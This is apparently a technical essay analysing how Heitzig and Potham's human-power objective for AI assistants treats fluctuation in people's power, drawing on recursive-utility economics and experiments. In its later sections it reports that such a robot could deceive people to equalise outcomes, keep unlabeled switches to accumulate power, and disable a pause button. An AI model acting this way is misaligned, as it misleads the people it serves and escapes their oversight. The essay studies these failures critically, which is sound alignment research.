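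An objective averse only to unevenness over time favors persistent outcomes, which is worse than ignoring persistence. It assigns a value of 5 to the single toss that fixes a person's power at 2 or 8 for both periods, but at most 4.74 to separate tosses in each period. A system with this objective and no risk aversion would therefore settle a person's power once by lottery rather than give them a new chance in each period, and those who lost would stay at the lower level throughout.

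When risk aversion exceeds aversion to unevenness, the preference for early news conflicts with the preference for separate chances in each period. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Stanca, 2023) compares one coin toss that decides all future consumption with a new toss in each period. The single toss reveals everything at once, while repeated tosses let good luck in one period offset bad luck in another. Under Epstein–Zin preferences that favor early news, this offsetting matters more than the early news. In the table, the objective averse only to risk values separate tosses at 4.24, even when the second comes late, and the single toss at 4.

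Stanca applies this to social mobility by asking how progressive an income tax should be in a simplified model where families pass on skills and parents invest in their children's education. Under standard logarithmic preferences, the best rate of progressivity is 33 percent when innate ability isn't inherited and 35 percent when it persists strongly between generations. Raising risk aversion to 10 with Epstein–Zin preferences increases these rates to about 45 and 52 percent, and makes the best tax depend more on persistence. An AI system with a similar objective would have a stronger reason to help people out of long spells of low power than to smooth brief ones.

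### What experiments have measured

Andersen and colleagues set out to measure the two attitudes separately in 413 adults chosen to represent the Danish population. One task measured risk attitudes with lotteries payable the same day. Another measured discounting by offering a smaller sum sooner or a larger one later. In the third, participants chose between lotteries that paid out on two dates, two weeks to a year apart. One lottery paid a large amount on one date and a small amount on the other, with chance deciding which came first. The other paid either large amounts on both dates or small amounts on both. In one version, the large amount was 3,850 kroner and the small amount was 100.

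The researchers needed all three tasks because someone who avoids the all-or-nothing lottery might just dislike risk on any single date. They estimated the parameters jointly and found an aversion to unevenness of 0.35 and a discount rate of 11.4 percent a year. Their separate parameter for risk to the whole sequence was 0.32, and they could statistically rule out zero, the additive case. In the 3,850-kroner version with even odds, the all-or-nothing lottery pays an average total of 3,950 kroner. The estimates imply that people would give up 1,522 kroner of that to avoid the risk, including 612 kroner due to correlation aversion.

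Setting the risk parameter for the whole sequence to zero, which makes the model additive, raised the estimated aversion to unevenness from 0.35 to 0.55 and made the model fit the choices much less well. The higher estimate included some of people's dislike of risk. If power worked like these payments, using the higher estimate would lower the steady level equivalent to 2 then 8 from 4.65 to 4.45. An AI system using it would give up about 0.55 units of average power to remove the fluctuation, while the people in the experiment would give up only about 0.35.

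For a gamble that affects both dates together, the combined estimates give a risk aversion of about 0.56. The coin toss between the paths 2, 2 and 8, 8 would then be worth 4.44, slightly less than the certain path at 4.65. In the Danish results, risk aversion is therefore somewhat stronger than dislike of unevenness over time, but the two are fairly close.

These numbers depend on the mathematical form that the researchers assumed. Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, avoided that assumption in an experiment with 256 students in Rotterdam. Each student faced lotteries that paid 5 or 10 euros on each of two dates. Depending on the lottery, the two payments always matched, always differed, or were independent. For each lottery, Rohde and Yu measured how much money the student would accept today instead, so students never had to compare the kinds of correlation directly.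 Earlier experiments had asked for direct comparisons, which can make people react more strongly to a difference than they otherwise would.

On average, students valued the opposite payments more than the matching ones, by 6 to 8 percent of the value of the independent lottery. Most of this gap came from a preference for opposite payments over independent ones. The average difference between independent and matching payments was close to zero, although statistical tests suggested a slight aversion to matching payments in two of the three time frames. The result is better evidence that students value offsetting luck than that they fear persistent luck.

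The students also varied a great deal. For each type of correlation and each pair of dates, between 29 and 46 percent were neutral and between 21 and 31 percent preferred more correlation. Only 12 of the 251 students in the analysis were consistently averse to matching payments and consistently drawn to opposite ones. Andersen and colleagues used a fitted model to predict that only about 5 percent of their sample were neutral or correlation-seeking, whereas Rohde and Yu classified each student by that student's own answers. A single parameter for the whole population would misrepresent many of these people.

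### Is the price of early resolution too high?

Epstein and colleagues object to the parameter values that finance researchers use, not to the separation itself. Bansal and Yaron's well-known model of why stocks earn so much more than safe assets combines small but long-lasting changes in consumption growth with a risk aversion of 7.5 or 10 and an aversion to unevenness of about 0.67. Epstein and colleagues calculate how much a person with these preferences would give up to learn next month what all their future consumption will be, without being able to act on the news. With volatility held constant, the person would give up 23 percent of lifetime consumption at the lower risk aversion and 29 percent at the higher.

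The price depends on how long shocks last. If growth is independent from month to month, the same preferences imply prices of only about 7 to 10 percent. In a model where the probability of rare disasters rises and falls slowly, the price is 42 percent. Epstein and colleagues find such prices implausible based on introspection, which they admit is subjective.

Epstein and colleagues consider two defenses of a high price for early news. The first, suggested by Kreps and Porteus, is that early news might help with planning that the model leaves out, but Epstein and colleagues want a more concrete account of how this could be worth so much. The second is that waiting makes people anxious. However, anxiety presumably grows with the length of the wait, so people would become less willing to take a given gamble as its date moved further away, and this would make their preferences inconsistent over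 time. The recursion rules out this inconsistency, so anxiety can't justify the price within the model. Epstein and colleagues add that many people decline to learn medical test results even when the information would be useful, which suggests that some would pay to avoid early news.

Experiments also count against the timing part of the model. Kubler and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Meissner and Pfeiffer that directly measured what people would pay for early resolution of uncertainty. About 40 percent of participants were indifferent to timing. The researchers also predicted what each participant would pay from separately measured risk and time preferences, and these predictions were negatively correlated with the direct measurements. Rohde and Yu had half their students learn the results at the end of the session and half only when the money arrived, and the difference in timing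 had no effect on correlation aversion.

The objection is much weaker when the two parameters are close. With independent growth and the same aversion to unevenness, Epstein and colleagues calculate a price of 1.2 percent at a risk aversion of 2. If a designer put the Danish estimates into the recursion, the two separate tosses between 2 and 8 would be worth 4.55 if both were made at the start and 4.49 if the second were made later, a difference of about 1 percent. The high prices come mainly from a large gap between the parameters. Finance researchers needed that gap to fit stock returns, which the designer of an AI system doesn't have to do.

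Stanca reaches a similar conclusion about persistence. The parameters of the Bansal and Yaron model imply that a person would give up 30 or 40 percent of their wealth to remove all persistence from consumption growth. He finds that a risk aversion of only about 1 to 1.2 is enough to match the correlation aversion in Rohde and Yu's experiment. He also proposes a more flexible function that partly separates risk aversion from the desire for early news but has an extra parameter.

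Kubler and colleagues instead propose returning to Selden's method, under which the date of a toss doesn't matter, and accepting some time inconsistency. They show that the standard models can't combine this indifference to dates with time consistency and a full separation of attitudes to time and risk for every possible prospect, but that Selden's method combines all three under a special condition. For a given date, the certainty equivalent of proportional growth over the next period must be the same in every situation the person might be in. In an investment example where the condition fails and risk aversion is 10, the inconsistency reduces welfare by about 1 percent when aversion to unevenness is moderate and by about 4 percent when it is low.

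The condition will often fail for power. An illness reduces what a person can do now and makes their recovery uncertain, so their prospects for growth differ from those of someone who stayed healthy. The small losses in the investment example are weak evidence of how much harm the inconsistency would do in such a case.

### Choosing something worse in every case

Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017), in *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, find a more basic problem with several of the models suggested by Epstein and Zin and by Weil. Someone whose preferences fit these models can pick an option even when another is better however the uncertainty turns out. The paper calls preferences monotone if they rule this out, which is a stronger requirement than the monotonicity in the previous section, where there was no uncertainty.

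For example, the objective averse only to risk values a path known with certainty at its plain average. Under one plan, the person has power 8 in the first period, and a coin then decides between 2 and 8 for the second. Under the other, the person has 2 in the first period, and the same coin decides between 7.8 and 13.8. The first plan averages 5 or 8 and the second averages 4.9 or 7.9, so the first is better by 0.1 whichever way the coin lands.

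The recursion nevertheless ranks the worse plan higher. Under the logarithm, the second period is worth $\sqrt{2 \times 8} = 4$ in the better plan, for a total value of (8 + 4)/2 = 6. In the worse plan, the second period is worth $\sqrt{7.8 \times 13.8} = 10.4$, for a total value of about 6.2. The system evaluates the toss using only the power that comes after it, so it penalizes a drop from 8 to 2 heavily even though the person has already had a period at 8. Moving power into the second period reduces that penalty.

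A person whose assistant made this trade would give up 6 units of power this year for 5.8 more next year and be worse off either way. Heitzig and Potham mention redistribution between time points as a possible effect of their 2025 objective but leave open whether it is undesirable. The redistribution is clearly undesirable here, according to the objective's ranking of certain paths.

The designer could avoid the problem by applying the aversion to risk to the value of the whole path, as Andersen and colleagues do. The better plan then scores $\sqrt{5 \times 8} = 6.32$ and the worse one $\sqrt{4.9 \times 7.9} = 6.22$. The date of a toss also stops mattering. But past power now affects decisions about the future. Suppose the person can have a certain 4.5 next period or an even chance of 2 or 8. The system takes the certain 4.5 if their power was 2 in the last period, but gambles if it was 100.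 That might make sense for money, which people can save, but not for health.

The designer could also keep logarithmic aversion to unevenness and vary only the aversion to risk. This gives what economists call risk-sensitive preferences, which Bommier and colleagues find are monotone, so the rows of the table with $\varepsilon = 1$ don't have the problem. In *Risk Aversion and Precautionary Savings in Dynamic Settings*, Bommier and Le Grand (2019) prove that in a model where people have monotone recursive preferences and face uncertain income, more risk aversion always leads them to save more. If this result carried over to power, a designer could be confident that raising $\gamma$ would make the system build up larger reserves.

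Stanca shows that in this family the preference about timing also disappears if the objective doesn't discount the future. With two periods and one degree of risk aversion, the objective then ranks prospects by the expected value of $-1/(x_1 x_2)$. The certain path 2, 8 is still worth 4, and the toss between 2, 2 and 8, 8 is worth 2.74. Separate tosses for the two periods are worth 3.2, whether the second toss happens early or late.

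A drawback of that objective is that its aversion to lifelong gambles grows with the number of periods. Its risk aversion is 2 for a gamble confined to one period, 3 for a gamble that sets the level in two periods, and 51 for one that sets the level in fifty. An even chance of 2 or 8 for fifty years would be worth about as much as a certain 2.03. A system with this objective would refuse almost any risk to a person's long-term power, including an operation with excellent odds of restoring it.

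*Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) questions the requirement and proposes a different notion of monotonicity that allows a wider range of recursive preferences. But the person in the example still ends up worse off whichever way the coin lands.

### From consumption to power

Designers can already compute with these objectives. *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the equation for the best achievable value has exactly one solution, including in the Epstein–Zin case. *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026) studies when the recursion gives a unique value even if consumption has no upper limit. Without a unique value, a system could follow the recursion correctly and still have no definite ranking of its options.

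Learning values from experience is harder with the Epstein–Zin recursion than with a plain sum. Ordinary reinforcement learning can update its estimates from a single observed next state because the value it estimates is an average. The Epstein–Zin recursion applies a power function to an average, so a single observation gives a biased estimate of the result. *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility Using First-order Conditions* (2026) applies neural networks to a household with four sources of randomness and a borrowing limit. *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility* (2026) cites work on time-consistent reinforcement learning for consumption under Epstein–Zin preferences. These methods concern consumption, and using them for power would also require a model of what people can do in each state.

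The parameter values are harder to apply to power than the methods are. The experiments paid money into bank accounts, and participants could spend it whenever they liked. Someone who receives 10 euros today and 5 next month doesn't have to consume twice as much today, so their choices may reveal little about how they feel about uneven consumption, and even less about how they feel about uneven control over their lives. The finance estimates come from the prices of risky assets, and power has no such prices.

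The stakes also differ in kind, because someone who loses power five years in a row may use up the savings and contacts that would have helped them recover, while someone who loses a few euros on two dates won't. People might therefore be more averse to persistent losses of power than to persistent losses of small payments, or this difference might disappear once a forward-looking measure accounts for the later losses.

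A direct study would have to ask people to choose between prospects that differ in what they would be able to do. Researchers could ask patients to choose between a treatment that is certain to leave them housebound for one year out of two and a treatment with even odds of leaving them housebound for both years or neither. The researchers would need to specify when the patient learns the result and whether the patient can use the news to plan, since either could change the answer. Without such evidence, a designer might set the parameters for dislike of unevenness and dislike of risk equal as a neutral default. The system would then treat the two treatments as equally good, though many patients might prefer one of them.

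## How does Heitzig and Potham's human-power objective treat fluctuation?

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 objective has equal aversion to unevenness and risk, like the default just described. It also combines everyone's power within each period before comparing periods, so how heavily it penalizes fluctuation in one person's power depends on what happens to other people at the same time.

### From goals to actions

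The AI system, which the paper calls the robot, starts with a model of how each person would behave for each goal they might have. With some probability the person acts out of habit. Otherwise they usually pick the action most likely to achieve the goal. Each person in the model has fixed beliefs about what other people will do, based partly on social norms, and expects the robot to take the worst action it hasn't committed to avoid. Heitzig and Potham chose this last assumption, which isn't meant to be realistic, to give the robot a reason to make commitments, because people can plan better when they know what it won't do.

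The robot then estimates the probability $C_h(s,g)$ that person $h$ would reach goal $g$ from state $s$, this time using its own actual policy instead of the worst case. For the person's power, it uses the earlier sum over goals without the logarithm:

$$X_h(s) = \sum_g C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

The levels 2 and 8 in the examples below are values of $X_h$, not bits.

Next, the robot combines people into a score for the current period:

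$$U(s) = -\Big(\sum_h X_h(s)^{-\xi}\Big)^{\eta}.$$

The score is negative and approaches zero as everyone's power grows. A recursion adds up the expected scores over time, with discount factor $\gamma_r$:

$$V(s) = U(s) + \gamma_r\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s').$$

Finally, the robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to $(-Q)^{-\beta_r}$, where $Q$ is the expected discounted value of what follows the action. With $\beta_r = 5$, it would be 32 times as likely to choose an action with $Q = -1$ as one with $Q = -2$.

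### The reasons for the exponents

Heitzig and Potham use power functions so that the robot's policy stays the same if a change in circumstances multiplies every goal's probability by the same factor. With power functions, a common factor in the probabilities becomes a common factor in the values, which cancels when the robot compares actions.

Heitzig and Potham (2026) argue by symmetry that the exponent $\zeta$, which makes unreliable options count for less, should be exactly 2. A person who fully controls which of $k$ outcomes occurs has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. If each outcome instead occurs with probability $1/k$ whatever the person does, $\zeta = 2$ gives $-\log_2 k$ bits, as far below zero as full control is above it.

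The exponent $\xi$ sets the aversion to inequality between people. With $\xi = 1$, reducing someone from two assured goals to one lowers the sum by ½. Raising another person from two to any larger number adds less than ½, so the robot would never take away one person's last choice to empower one other person who already has a choice. This protection is weaker when many people would benefit. By the condition in the 2026 paper, ruling out the same trade when 1,000 people would benefit would require a $\xi$ of about 10.

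Heitzig and Potham add the parameter $\eta$ to limit trade-offs between present and later power. They require it to be above 1 and use 1.1 in their experiment. The supplement gives two reasons to keep $\eta$ close to 1, both computational rather than about how much smoothing people would want. When the robot plans over a shortened horizon, the bound on its error grows with $\eta$ if people may have very little power. Error also grows with $\eta$ when robots serving separate groups combine their estimates.

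Heitzig and Potham keep $\beta_r$ finite so that the robot explores and doesn't fully maximize their measure of human power, which may miss aspects of power that matter.

### One person, then two

For a single person, the score in each period reduces to $-X^{-\xi\eta}$, one of the concave functions from the discussion of Atkinson's index, with curvature $\varepsilon = 1 + \xi\eta$. The objective penalizes fluctuation in one person's power even at $\eta = 1$, because with $\xi = 1$ the score is $-1/X$. The path 2, 8 then scores the same as a steady power of 3.2. Raising $\eta$ to 1.1 lowers that figure only to 3.14, so nearly all of the penalty on fluctuation comes from $\xi$, the exponent that Heitzig and Potham chose to limit inequality between people.

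An example with two people, Ana and Ben, shows what $\eta$ adds. The table gives total scores over two equally weighted periods, with $\xi = 1$.

| Power paths | $\eta = 1$ | $\eta = 1.1$ | $\eta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have 5, then 5 | −0.80 | −0.73 | −0.32 |
| Ana has 2, then 8; Ben has 8, then 2 | −1.25 | −1.19 | −0.78 |
| Ana always has 2; Ben always has 8 | −1.25 | −1.19 | −0.78 |
| Both have 2, then 8 | −1.25 | −1.22 | −1.06 |

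The score doesn't depend on who holds which level within a period. Swapping levels therefore scores the same as keeping them, for any $\eta$, even though swapping makes each person's power fluctuate and keeping them leaves Ana at 2 throughout. Raising $\eta$ above 1 only lowers the relative score of the last row, where both people have their bad period at the same time.

In an example with two people whose power is 1 or 2 bits, Heitzig and Potham want the robot to prefer the path on which the two swap levels to the one on which both rise from 1 to 2 bits. They describe the swap as having a more homogeneous distribution of power along time. But each person has one period at 1 bit and one at 2 bits on both paths, so power is more evenly distributed over time only for the pair taken together.

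The penalty for Ana's fluctuation therefore depends on Ben's power. With $\eta = 2$, if Ben has 8 and then 2, Ana's path of 2 and then 8 is worth as much as a steady 3.5. If Ben also has 2 and then 8, Ana's path is worth only a steady 2.6. The exponent makes anyone's power count for more in periods when others have little, so Ana's good period is more valuable when it coincides with Ben's bad one.

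In a large population where everybody else's power falls from 8 to 2, Ana's rise from 2 to 8 is worth the same as a steady 5. This is the plain average of 2 and 8, so her fluctuation is no longer penalized. If the others' power fell further, the robot would prefer Ana's power to fluctuate this way rather than stay at 5. The effect is small at $\eta = 1.1$, where her path in the large population is worth 3.3, compared with 3.2 if the others' power stayed level.

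Because $\eta$ must exceed 1, the curvature within a lone person's life, $1 + \xi\eta$, is always larger than the curvature between people, $1 + \xi$. So a designer who thinks that inequality between people is worse than unevenness within a life can't express this view in the 2025 version.

The 2026 version allows any $\eta$ above zero, so the designer could set it to 0.5. The robot would then prefer both people to have 2 and then 8 (−1.50) over having them swap (−1.58), which reverses the preference in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 example. With this order of aggregation, a robot that smooths power less within each life also prefers people to have their bad periods at the same time.

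The formula takes the set of people as given. If that set grew with each birth, every newborn would add a term to the sum and lower the score even though nobody had lost any power. With an $\eta$ above 1, a birth would lower the score more when existing people had little power. Heitzig and Potham expect such problems from population ethics to arise in very large settings.

### Do the axioms require a penalty?

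Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive the step that combines power over time from eight conditions and list three kinds of formula that satisfy them. One is a plain discounted sum of combined power in bits, another favors unevenness over time, and a third penalizes it. They choose the penalty because they want the robot to even out power over time, so it appears to be a free choice that the conditions don't require.

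One of the eight conditions already seems to settle the matter, though. It requires that adding a final period in which everybody has unlimited power leave the value of a path unchanged. Such a period would add an infinite amount under a plain sum or the formula that favors unevenness, so only the formula with a penalty satisfies the condition.

Heitzig and Potham justify the condition by their focus on disempowerment, which they think should matter more than gains in power when power is already high. Someone who thinks a year of enormous power would make a life go better has a reason to reject the condition, and therefore this argument for the penalty.

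### Which risks does each exponent cover?

Because the recursion adds up expected scores, $\eta$ applies across possible futures as well as across periods. Suppose a coin flip decides whether Ana and Ben both have 2 for two periods or both have 8 for two periods. With $\eta = 2$, the expected score is −1.06, the same as if both were certain to have 2 in the first period and 8 in the second. The objective is a form of discounted expected utility, so it can't separate aversion to risk from aversion to fluctuation over time, whereas an Epstein–Zin recursion can.

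The objective also ignores individual risk when the risks offset each other. A coin flip that gives one person 8 for life and the other 2 scores the same as assigning Ana the 2 and the other person the 8. The objective gives no weight to a person's preference for a fair chance over a certain loss.

The exponent $\zeta$ covers a different uncertainty, which is whether a person who pursued a goal would succeed. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone can attain any of four goals or only the goal of staying at home. Before the toss, staying at home has probability 1 and the other three goals have probability ½. With $\zeta = 2$, the person's power is $1 + 3 \times ¼ = 1.75$. After the toss, their power is either 4 or 1, and $\zeta$ no longer matters. With $\xi = \eta = 1$, the expected score for that period is −0.625, the same as for a guaranteed power of 1.6. So $\zeta$ applies to the coin's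 uncertainty if the robot measures the person's power before the toss, and another exponent applies if it measures afterward. An objective that adds both measurements counts that uncertainty twice.

The 2026 paper adds a parameter $\rho$ for risk. If $P(s)$ is people's combined power in bits, the value of a state becomes

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}.$$

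With $\rho = 1$, this ranks states exactly as the 2025 formula does. With $\rho = 2$, one person and $\xi\eta = 1$, a certain path of 2 then 8 is still worth the same as a steady 3.2, but the value of an even chance of a steady 2 or a steady 8 falls from 3.2 to 2.74, so the robot would now choose the foreseeable dip over the lifelong gamble.

Heitzig and Potham point out that only $\rho = 1$ satisfies the usual kind of recursion. Other values of $\rho$ slow computation and can also make the robot reverse its preferences as periods pass, because its objective covers only the present and future. Suppose somebody's power will be 1 next period, followed by either a certain 2.9 or an even chance of 2 or 8. With $\rho = 2$, a robot considering both periods prefers the gamble, which it values the same as a certain 3.07 in the later period. Once the first period is over, it drops out of the formula.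 The gamble is then worth only 2.74, so the robot switches to the certain 2.9.

### Valuing each person's path separately

The reverse order, from the appendix to the 2026 paper, values each person's lifetime first. For known paths with equal weights, it ranks options by

$$-\sum_h \Big(\sum_t X_{h,t}^{-\eta}\Big)^{\xi}.$$

Ana's sequence of 2 then 8 now has the same equivalent steady level whatever happens to Ben. With $\eta = 1$ and $\xi = 2$, the swap and the case where both have 2 then 8 each score −0.78, while keeping Ana at 2 and Ben at 8 scores −1.06. The robot is now indifferent to whether bad periods coincide, and it prefers taking turns to permanent inequality, whether or not taking turns is good.

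The designer needs to reset the exponents when the order changes, because keeping $\xi = 1$ would make the combination across people a plain sum, and all three cases would tie again. The new order also lets the designer penalize unevenness within a life less than inequality between lives. Setting $\eta = 0.5$ and $\xi = 2$ gives a curvature of 1.5 within a life and 2 between people who each have steady power.

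Heitzig and Potham keep their main order for reasons they call pragmatic. It measures humanity's present power, which helps in thinking about the balance between generations or between people and AI systems. It yields a reward for each state, so the robot can use reinforcement learning. It also follows common practice in growth and climate economics, although they note that welfare philosophers more often aggregate within each life first.

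Their remaining reason is that present and long-term power could together constrain a robot that otherwise helps its user. They suggest permitting an action only if the expected future is worth at least as much as holding combined power at its current level forever.

Such a constraint would apply inconsistently to anyone whose power already fluctuates. For example, suppose one person with $\xi\eta = 1$ has power that alternates between 2 in winter and 8 in summer, which is equivalent to a steady power of about 3.2. The robot could leave things as they are in winter, because 3.2 is above 2, but doing the same in summer would break the constraint, because 3.2 is below 8.

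The reverse order has drawbacks that these reasons only partly make up for. The robot needs a separate long-term value for every person, and with $\xi$ above 1 its overall value isn't a sum of rewards for each state. It can also abandon its original plan. At the start, it prefers having Ana and Ben swap to leaving Ana at 2. After the first period, each lifetime value counts only what is still to come. Whether or not they swap, one of them will have 2 and the other 8, so the two options tie, and even a slight disadvantage to swapping would make the robot cancel Ana's turn. To prevent this, the designer would have to make the robot remember past power or bind it to the original plan.

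Using an Epstein–Zin recursion for each person would separate risk from unevenness in their lifetime value and avoid some of the inconsistency that comes with $\rho$. It would not protect Ana's turn, because her loss comes from combining people's remaining prospects. The designer would also have to accept the preference the recursion implies about when people learn their futures.

### How strongly would the robot act on the penalty?

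A robot that chooses softly sometimes picks an option it ranks lower. With the settings from the experiment ($\eta = 1.1$, $\beta_r = 5$) and only the two periods at stake, it would choose the swap just 53 percent of the time over the path on which Ana and Ben suffer together. For one person, it would choose a steady 5 over 2 then 8 about 93 percent of the time, mostly because of $\xi$.

This protection weakens as the population grows, because the probabilities depend on the ratio of total values. Suppose 1,000 people each have power 5, and one of the robot's two actions would permanently reduce one person's power to 1. The total changes by less than half a percent, so the robot would choose the harmless action only about 50.5 percent of the time. To choose it 99 percent of the time, the robot would need a $\beta_r$ above 1,000, which would remove most of the caution that softness is meant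 to provide.

When the robot does follow its ranking closely, brief, deep drops in power weigh heavily in its decisions. The pause-button example described at the start understates this because the 2026 proof states the person's power in bits but evaluates it with the formula for numbers of goals. With the paper's own formula for bits and $\xi\eta = 1$, a pause that lowers power by 10 bits is acceptable only if the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1 in 1,000, rather than about 1 in 11 as in the proof. A correctly built robot would disable the button for far more people than the paper suggests.

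### The example situations

In another of the 2025 paper's examples, the robot could give a person with an effective power of 100 a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds a little power because it gives the person one more option. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot provides it only if the chance that the person takes it at each step is below roughly one in a million. If the coma lasted a single step instead, the same calculation would give a threshold about 100 times higher. The objective has no separate term for decline, so permanence matters only because it affects more periods.

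When the robot can divide resources between two people, it splits them equally unless power rises very steeply with resources. The same mathematics applies to dividing help between two periods of one person's life. Suppose the person's power in bits equals the square of the help they receive. One unit of help in a single period then gives them 1 bit in that period, while half a unit in each period gives them ¼ bit in each. The robot concentrates the help if $\xi\eta = 1$, because spreading it would lose more in total power than it would gain in steadiness.

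In other examples, the robot allows for human error. It offers a limited menu of about $(e^{\beta_h} - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$ options, where $\beta_h$ measures the person's rationality, which gives 19 options for $\zeta = 2$ and $\beta_h = 3$. It also asks for confirmation before acting on a command. With a 10 percent error rate, it asks for confirmation twice in the 2025 calculation but only once in the 2026 calculation, because the revised formula also counts the delay in the final, successful round.

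The robot tends to make binding commitments and follow norms such as driving on the right, since both help people predict what will happen. But it may also accumulate power. For example, if it opens boxes of switches and only some of the switches have labels that people can read, it gives people those switches and keeps the rest.

The robot may even mislead people to make their power more equal. In one example, two people each do better by defecting if they expect the other to cooperate. If the robot makes each of them wrongly expect the other to defect, both cooperate, and each reaches their goal with probability ¾. With correct beliefs, one would succeed for certain and the other with probability only ⅓. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = \eta = 1$, deceiving them scores −3.6 and leaving their beliefs correct scores −10, so the robot has a motive to lie in this example.

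### What the experiment tested

The locked-door experiment is the only simulation in the two papers. The robot first learned how the simulated person would act for each possible goal, with extra rewards for moving closer to the goal to speed up that stage. It then learned its own policy from the person's power, using a table of values for every situation. The person's goal had a 1 percent chance of changing at each step.

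The five runs provide no evidence about the penalty for fluctuation. All of them used $\eta = 1.1$ and only one person. With one person, collective and individual fluctuation are the same, and $\eta$ only raises the exponent in the score from 1 to 1.1. The robot also had no choice between steady and volatile power with a similar average. Unlocking the door raises the person's power from then on, so a plain sum would reward it too.

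The 2026 paper contains no new learning experiments and leaves large-scale tests to a companion paper. It does suggest one protection against fluctuation that the robot itself causes. If people come to depend on the robot, their power will drop when it fails. The designer can make the robot plan as though it might stop working at any step, so that it favors arrangements that leave people capable without it.

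### Later work

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, also compared three measures in random simulated environments: goal-based power, empowerment, and how much a person's behavior reveals about their goal. The measures were correlated but ranked the same state best only about half the time, so an assistant that smoothed one could leave another fluctuating.

They also derive a way to monitor power from records of people's interactions with a deployed system. It compares how often people who pursue a goal achieve it with how often the goal would come about by chance. Designers could repeat this over successive stretches of time to get a rough power path for a group of users. However, the analysis covers only one person within one stretch of time, not how to combine the results over time.

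A companion manuscript studies how an objective based on attaining goals can be gamed through the choice of which goals to count. The 2026 paper acknowledges a related problem, that some goals come in many more variations than others. If a list counted 100 television channels as separate goals and leaving the house as one, a broken television would count as a near-total loss of power, while being confined at home would barely change the measure. How much a person's measured power fluctuates can therefore depend on how somebody wrote the list.

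The latest version of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* finds that bystanders lose empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of generated environments, depending on the conditions. The study measures this loss by adding up the bystander's discounted empowerment over time and comparing the total with the total under a reference assistant. A bystander whose control fluctuated unpredictably would not count as disempowered if the total stayed the same.

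Testing the time exponent would require at least two simulated people and a robot that could make their bad periods coincide, alternate or fall permanently on one of them. Running the same environment with $\eta$ at 1, 1.1 and 2, under each order of aggregation, would show whether the differences in the table persist despite learning errors and soft choice.

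## Can an objective penalize change itself?

Without discounting, a sum of logarithms gives the paths 2, 8, 2, 8 and 2, 2, 8, 8 the same score, 5.55, even though power moves by a total of 18 on the first and 6 on the second. If each move burdens the person, for example by making them find new carers or make new plans, the objective needs a term that depends on the order of the power levels.

### A cost for every change

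Gilboa's *Expectation and Variation in Multi-Period Decisions* (1989) starts from a similar case, in which someone's payoff is high (H) or low (L) in each of four periods. All periods matter equally, but each change of level has an adjustment cost. This person would plausibly rank HHLL and LLHH as equally good, and both above LHLH and HLHL.

Adding up a separate value for each period cannot produce that ranking, even if every period has its own function. The paths H, H, L, L and L, H, L, H differ only in the first and last periods, so ranking H, H, L, L higher means that a high level adds more in the first period than in the last. The paths L, L, H, H and H, L, H, L also differ only in those two periods, but ranking L, L, H, H higher means the opposite.

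The assumption at fault is independence, under which changing a level that two paths share does not affect how they rank. Gilboa keeps a weaker version, the variation-preserving sure-thing principle. It applies when two paths have the same levels over some stretch of time and in the periods just before and after it.RepLacing the levels in that stretch with the same new levels in both paths must then leave their ranking unchanged. Because the paths match at the edges, the replacement changes the movement in both by the same amount.

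Together with more standard assumptions, including monotonicity, this principle leads to the formula

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t f(x_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=2}^{T} c_t\,\big|f(x_t)-f(x_{t-1})\big|.$$

Here $f$ assigns a value to each level of power, $p_t$ is the weight of period $t$, and $c_t$ is the weight of a change from period $t-1$ to period $t$. An objective that penalizes variation has a positive $c_t$ in every period.

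Gilboa considers the objection that adjustment costs belong in the payoffs themselves. This objection is serious when applied to power. If moving house leaves someone with few options for a month, a good measure of their power will already be low for that month, so penalizing the change would count the disruption twice. The penalty makes sense only for burdens that the measure leaves out, such as the effort of replanning.

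The penalty also changes how two people should share something. Suppose Ana and Ben swap power levels of 2 and 8 every period for four periods. Each person's power changes by a total of 18. If they take turns of two periods instead, each still spends two periods at each level, but the total change is only 6, so both are better off. Gilboa makes a similar point about two identical players in a repeated zero-sum game, who can both gain by avoiding swings even though one player's win in any round is the other's loss.

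### How heavy can the penalty be?

Let every period have a weight of 1, let $f(x)=x$, and let each unit of change cost $c$. Suppose the system can raise a person's power by $h$ for one period in the middle of a flat path. The sum of levels rises by $h$, but the path now has an extra rise of $h$ and an extra fall of $h$. The net gain is

$$h - 2ch = (1-2c)\,h,$$

which is negative if $c$ is greater than ½. The system would then withhold the extra power to keep the path flat. With $c = 0.6$, for example, it would score 4, 4, 4 at 12 and 4, 6, 4 at 11.6. The first and last periods each enter only one difference, so for them $c$ could be as high as 1. Gilboa's theorem gives the general condition, which is that a period's weight must be at least as large as the weights of the changes into and out of it combined.

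The limit of ½ applies when the objective measures changes on the same scale as levels. A designer who adds up logarithms of power but penalizes changes in raw power can break monotonicity with a much smaller weight. At power $x$, the logarithm rises by about $1/x$ per unit of power, so with $c = 0.1$, a small temporary gain lowers the score of anyone whose steady power is above 5.

Penalties based on squares have no safe weight if swings can be large. Suppose the score is the average level minus half the variance. The path 4, 4 scores 4. The path 4, 10 has an average of 7 and a variance of 9, so it scores 2.5, and the system would deny the person the extra 6 units even though nobody would be worse off if the person had them. The best second level is 6, which scores 4.5. In general, with a weight of $\lambda$ on the variance, extra power in a period lowers the score when that period's level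 is more than $1/(2\lambda)$ above the average.

That threshold depends on the unit of measurement. If one new unit of power equals two old ones, the same two paths become 2, 2 and 2, 5. They score 2 and 2.375, so the system now gives the person the extra power. The variance also doesn't depend on the order of the values, so it penalizes unevenness rather than change.

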